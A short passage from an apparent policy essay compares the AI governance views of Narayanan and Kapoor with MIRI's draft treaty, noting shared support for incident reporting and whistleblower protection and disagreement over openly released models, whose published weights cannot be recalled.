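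The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which they say would help however AI turns out. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on whistleblowers and on governments that can judge what developers are doing. The two sides disagree mainly about a further group of policies, which includes encouraging competition through openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. A government could change its research funding or competition policy within a year or two, but it could not recall model weights published in the meantime.
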